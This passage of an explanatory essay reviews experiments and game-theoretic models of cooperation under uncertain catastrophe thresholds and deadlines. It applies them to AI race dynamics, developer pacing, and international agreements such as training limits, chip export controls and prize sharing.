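In a later model, uncertain deadlines did reduce success. *Modeling behavioral experiments on uncertainty and cooperation with population-based reinforcement learning* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2021) simulated players who learn from their own payoffs instead of copying others. Each player has a probability of giving each amount in each round, and after a batch of games becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high payoffs. The researchers trained ten separate populations of 50 players and then mixed them, so that players had to cooperate with strangers, as in the laboratory.

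When the risk was high, fewer groups succeeded with an uncertain deadline than with a known one. Players also needed a higher risk before they cooperated reliably, and fewer of them gave an equal share. At intermediate risk, groups did better when players had more contribution amounts to choose from each round. The model is meant to reproduce the habits people bring to an experiment, not how they learn during it.

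Some of the simulated players gave more in the early rounds and seemed to reciprocate, which the researchers take as support for the Brussels finding. But these players choose only by round number, so they cannot react to what others give. The apparent reciprocity must arise because they all learned to give early, so high contributions tended to follow high contributions. The correlations in the Brussels data are therefore less convincing evidence of reciprocity, although the students, unlike the simulated players, could see what the others gave.

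### A threat in every round

A larger experiment, *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025), found less reciprocity when disaster could strike at any time. It tested 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 20 units to keep or contribute. In the main treatments, each round had a 10% or 40% chance of a check. If a check occurred and the group had contributed less than 60 of its 80 units in that round, its members lost everything they had earned so far. Some treatments also made the size of the loss or the threshold uncertain.

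Contributions were 27% higher than in a control game without disasters, and they rose over time while those in the control game fell. Yet only 36% of players matched their contributions to those of others, compared with 60% in the control game, while 56% gave a lot whatever the others did, compared with 24%. The groups still shared the cost unequally, because these players made up for others who gave little.

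The two experiments measured reciprocity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson counted players as unconditional cooperators if their predicted contributions always stayed above 10 units. The equal share needed to avoid disaster was 15, so a player who moved between 12 and 18 in response to the others would count as unconditional. A second analysis, which tested whether players moved towards the group average, also found less matching.

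The control game had no disaster, so the 27% increase shows the effect of a threat, not of uncertainty about its timing. A further treatment in Sweden came closer to a known date, with a check in every round. Players contributed more there than with a 40% chance of a check, but the danger was also greater. Only the current round's contributions counted, so players could not prepare for a later check by giving early.

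## What the findings imply for coordination on AI safety

The findings apply only partly to AI. Companies and governments that want to avoid an AI catastrophe don't know how much precaution is enough or how long they have, but most of the experiments made only one of these uncertain at a time. None of the experiments paid players for coming close to disaster.

### What the threshold and the deadline would be

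| In the game | For AI | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Players | AI companies, and the governments that can restrain them | Their resources are very unequal |
| Contribution | Slower development, later releases, spending on safety research | Slowing down can also mean losing a lead over rivals |
| Threshold | The amount of safety work needed before anyone can safely run a system of a given capability | It rises as systems become more capable |
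| Deadline | The day somebody first runs a system that could cause the catastrophe | The players' own speed moves it |

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards. These thresholds determine when a company has to take more care, but they don't show how much care would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

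Nobody knows what scale of AI training is dangerous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that sets the limit well on the cautious side, because they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. The treaty would ban the training of AI models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, fewer than developers used for several existing models.

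Dates are no easier to predict. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median forecasts for when AI could automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems might then produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. A group that plans for the middle of such a range can run out of time, as may have happened to some of the Brussels groups whose games ended early.

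### Attempts to apply the game to AI

Mengesha applies the threshold experiments to developers' safety policies and argues that cooperation collapses when the location or the consequences of a catastrophic threshold are uncertain. The claim about consequences is wrong, because in Magdeburg all ten groups that did not know the size of the loss avoided it. The claim about location fits the Magdeburg results but not those from Vienna.

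Mengesha's explanation is that players who are unsure how others will respond expect less cooperation from them. But in Magdeburg, a student who gave a €1 chip lost €0.80 by doing so, even if she trusted everyone else completely. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file what they plan to do in specified emergencies. Publishing these plans should help if mistrust is the obstacle, but if the incentives are the obstacle, participants may abandon their plans, as most Magdeburg students broke their pledges when the threshold was unknown. Mengesha also suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act as promised, and these would change the incentives.

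An earlier paper, *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020), models when AI researchers will follow ethics guidelines. It uses nearly the same evolutionary game as Santos and Pacheco, with a known and fixed share of cooperators needed for success. Cooperation spreads most easily when groups are small, following the guidelines requires little sacrifice and people believe the risk is high. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore favor agreements within small groups, such as single laboratories, over one set of principles for everyone. This advice is reasonable for harms that stay within the group, because their model treats a group with enough cooperators as safe whatever other groups do. But a catastrophe caused by one careless laboratory can also harm the careful ones.

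There appears to be no experiment in which people face an unknown threshold for a shared AI catastrophe. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), a study of 338 people. Players in pairs acted as competing companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round, without knowing which round would be the last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but a player who used it and then won or tied the race could lose everything. The chance of this rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

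The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In an exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. If two players were level and one had just played safe, her odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80% higher when her opponent had just chosen it. Reciprocity, which seemed to help groups in Brussels, can therefore spread unsafe choices too. The evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind is weaker, because it depends on which variables the analysis includes. Each player risked only her own earnings, so the game was not a collective-risk dilemma.

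AI models would cost less than human players, but they would probably be a poor substitute. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), five models played Milinski's game. Four of them gave about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. By contrast, none of Milinski's student groups reached the target at 10% risk.

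### Where AI departs from the laboratory games

One reckless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however careful the others are. In this respect AI resembles the weakest-link game, in which uncertainty did great damage even in Vienna. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of taking enough care, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American–Chinese agreement that left out other countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. Safety research is different because developers can share their results and the total matters. The Magdeburg and Vienna summation games are therefore a better guide to funding such research than to restraint in using dangerous systems.

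A second difference is that AI developers benefit from getting close to the danger. In the chips game, a chip that a player keeps is worth the same whatever the others do. A developer that keeps going gets a more capable product and perhaps a lead over its rivals, so it gives up the most by holding back when the race is close.

In AI development, the players also influence the deadline, whereas in the Brussels experiment a die ended the game regardless of how the students played. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave less time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and would draw money and people away from it. Slowing down therefore both reduces the immediate danger and leaves more time for safety work. But a single fast developer can also leave less time for everyone who had planned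 to contribute later.

### Whether a very large loss restores cooperation

In the chips game, a loss of €95 would make full safety an equilibrium even with the widest range of thresholds. That is more than eight times the value of all the chips a player holds. Extinction would be a far larger loss relative to the cost of precautions, so full safety might be an equilibrium even if the range of possible thresholds is wide.

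For example, suppose a developer believes that each extra month of safety work, up to 100 months, lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Another month is then worthwhile if the developer would lose more than 100 times as much in a catastrophe as it gives up by doing that month of work. If the developer thinks that doing too little safety work would lead to catastrophe only one time in ten, the loss has to be more than 1,000 times as large as what it gives up.

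This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not from an experiment, and it holds only if decision-makers count the whole loss. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so its managers will count only part of the loss unless they also care about their own lives and everyone else's.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even an enormous shared loss does not deter a race to be first. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy wins the prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the catastrophe if it is not.

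Suppose that deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 60, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the system has an even chance of being safe. The player who deploys first expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. The other gets no prize and expects −50, so deploying first is better by 20. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the expected results are −480 and −500, and the difference is still 20. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the difference because both players suffer it whoever deploys first. The suicide region is the range of prizes for which deploying first is better than letting a rival do so but still loses on average. With a catastrophe loss of 100, it runs from 20 to 120, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

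The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than −30, so a player who expects her rival to hold back should hold back too. Including that option makes the example a coordination game. Tan's defense is that the race has already begun and a player must take the rival's acceleration as given. The conclusion follows from this assumption, but the case for a treaty depends on whether rivals can be persuaded to stop, which can't be taken as given.

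The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out when holding back is the best response to a rival who holds back. This depends on the risk of losing control of AI, and on how bad that would be compared with how good winning would be. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, holding back is the best response when the risk is above 10%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two states, though it does not discuss Tan's argument. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe, which makes it more likely to lose. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, the paper's formulas give the results below. The cost of catastrophe is given as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

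| Chance that a racing state beats a pausing one | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 68% | Cost below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

The threat of a shared catastrophe can deter a race if it is severe enough, and it does so more easily when cutting corners gains less speed. But a pause looks attractive in this model partly because a state that pauses may still win, and with a system that carries no risk. A ban with no end date would be harder to accept. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that fear of losing control is growing, but these provide little evidence of how a government would weigh that fear against a lead over its rival.

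### Pacing against a known threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow development without government intervention.

In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop. The safety threshold, which is the highest capability that is currently safe, advances at a constant rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no risk until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk may grow as that firm gets further ahead of the threshold. Firms can race, which means always developing at full speed, or pace, which means slowing down so that safety can keep up. When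 firms pace, the one in the lead may wait for its rival.

To illustrate the incentives, suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 4%, and that safety advances at half that speed. Suppose also that firms discount future profits by 8% a year and that the risk of disaster is the same anywhere above the threshold.

| Yearly risk above the safety threshold | Result |
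|---|---|
| Below 3% | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not |
| 3% to 5% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 5% | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not |

If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains half of 10% − 4%, or three percentage points of profit growth a year. That gain is worth the danger if the risk is below 3%. Above 3%, both firms would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless may still do best to race. A leader that slows down against such a rival gives up half of 10%, or five points of growth, so even a temporary slowdown is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. Between 3% and 5%, the firms therefore face a coordination game.

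Pacing also depends on how far ahead of safety the firms already are. At a 4% risk, two equally advanced firms above the threshold will stop and wait if safety can catch up within about 2.8 years, and will otherwise keep racing. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. In an extension of the model, a firm sees what its rival has built only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys it. A firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it has built by the time the other responds. With the numbers above, pacing can be sustained with a delay of almost 13 years at a 4% risk, but only about one year at 3.1%. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the risk is barely high enough to justify it. If growth, discounting and risk were all ten times as fast, which may be closer to the AI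 industry, the longest delays that still allow pacing would be a tenth as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the delay.

In the model, both firms always know the exact safety threshold, so they can develop right up to it. Without that knowledge, they would have to leave a margin, and they might disagree about whether one of them had already crossed the threshold.

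### Trade restrictions and technology standards

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded from the Magdeburg results that negotiators should not rely on fear of a catastrophe whose threshold nobody knows. They recommended trade restrictions and technology standards, which give countries other reasons to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts trade in them with countries outside the treaty, so staying out costs more as more countries join. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, requires oil tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. Once enough ports require them, a tanker without them is of little use to its owner. In both cases, joining becomes worthwhile when enough others have joined, wherever the environmental threshold lies.

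The proposal by Scher and colleagues contains the closest counterparts for AI. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join. Chips with tamper-resistant monitoring could serve as a technology standard, as could a safety certificate if large markets and cloud companies demanded one. A limit on training would also replace an unknown danger threshold with a known legal one. But slightly exceeding that limit has no sudden consequence of its own, so the treaty has to impose a penalty like the one that followed from crossing a known catastrophe threshold in the laboratory.

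*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific agreement about the danger, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. The most capable AI systems have no obvious substitute. Loss of market access is also a weak threat to a developer that expects a decisive advantage from winning, or that can profit from a system without selling it.

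Tan proposes to reduce that advantage by sharing the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the prize to remove the racing incentive to deploy too early, and this share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying an uncertified system. To be fully effective, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

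An agreement to limit AI also needs a rule for when to relax the limits, and that rule is hard to write if nobody knows how much safety work is enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the remaining time preparing to race. Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

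Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far, so that members could respond before a country outside the agreement overtook them. But such short notice would leave the remaining members little time to respond to the one that withdrew.
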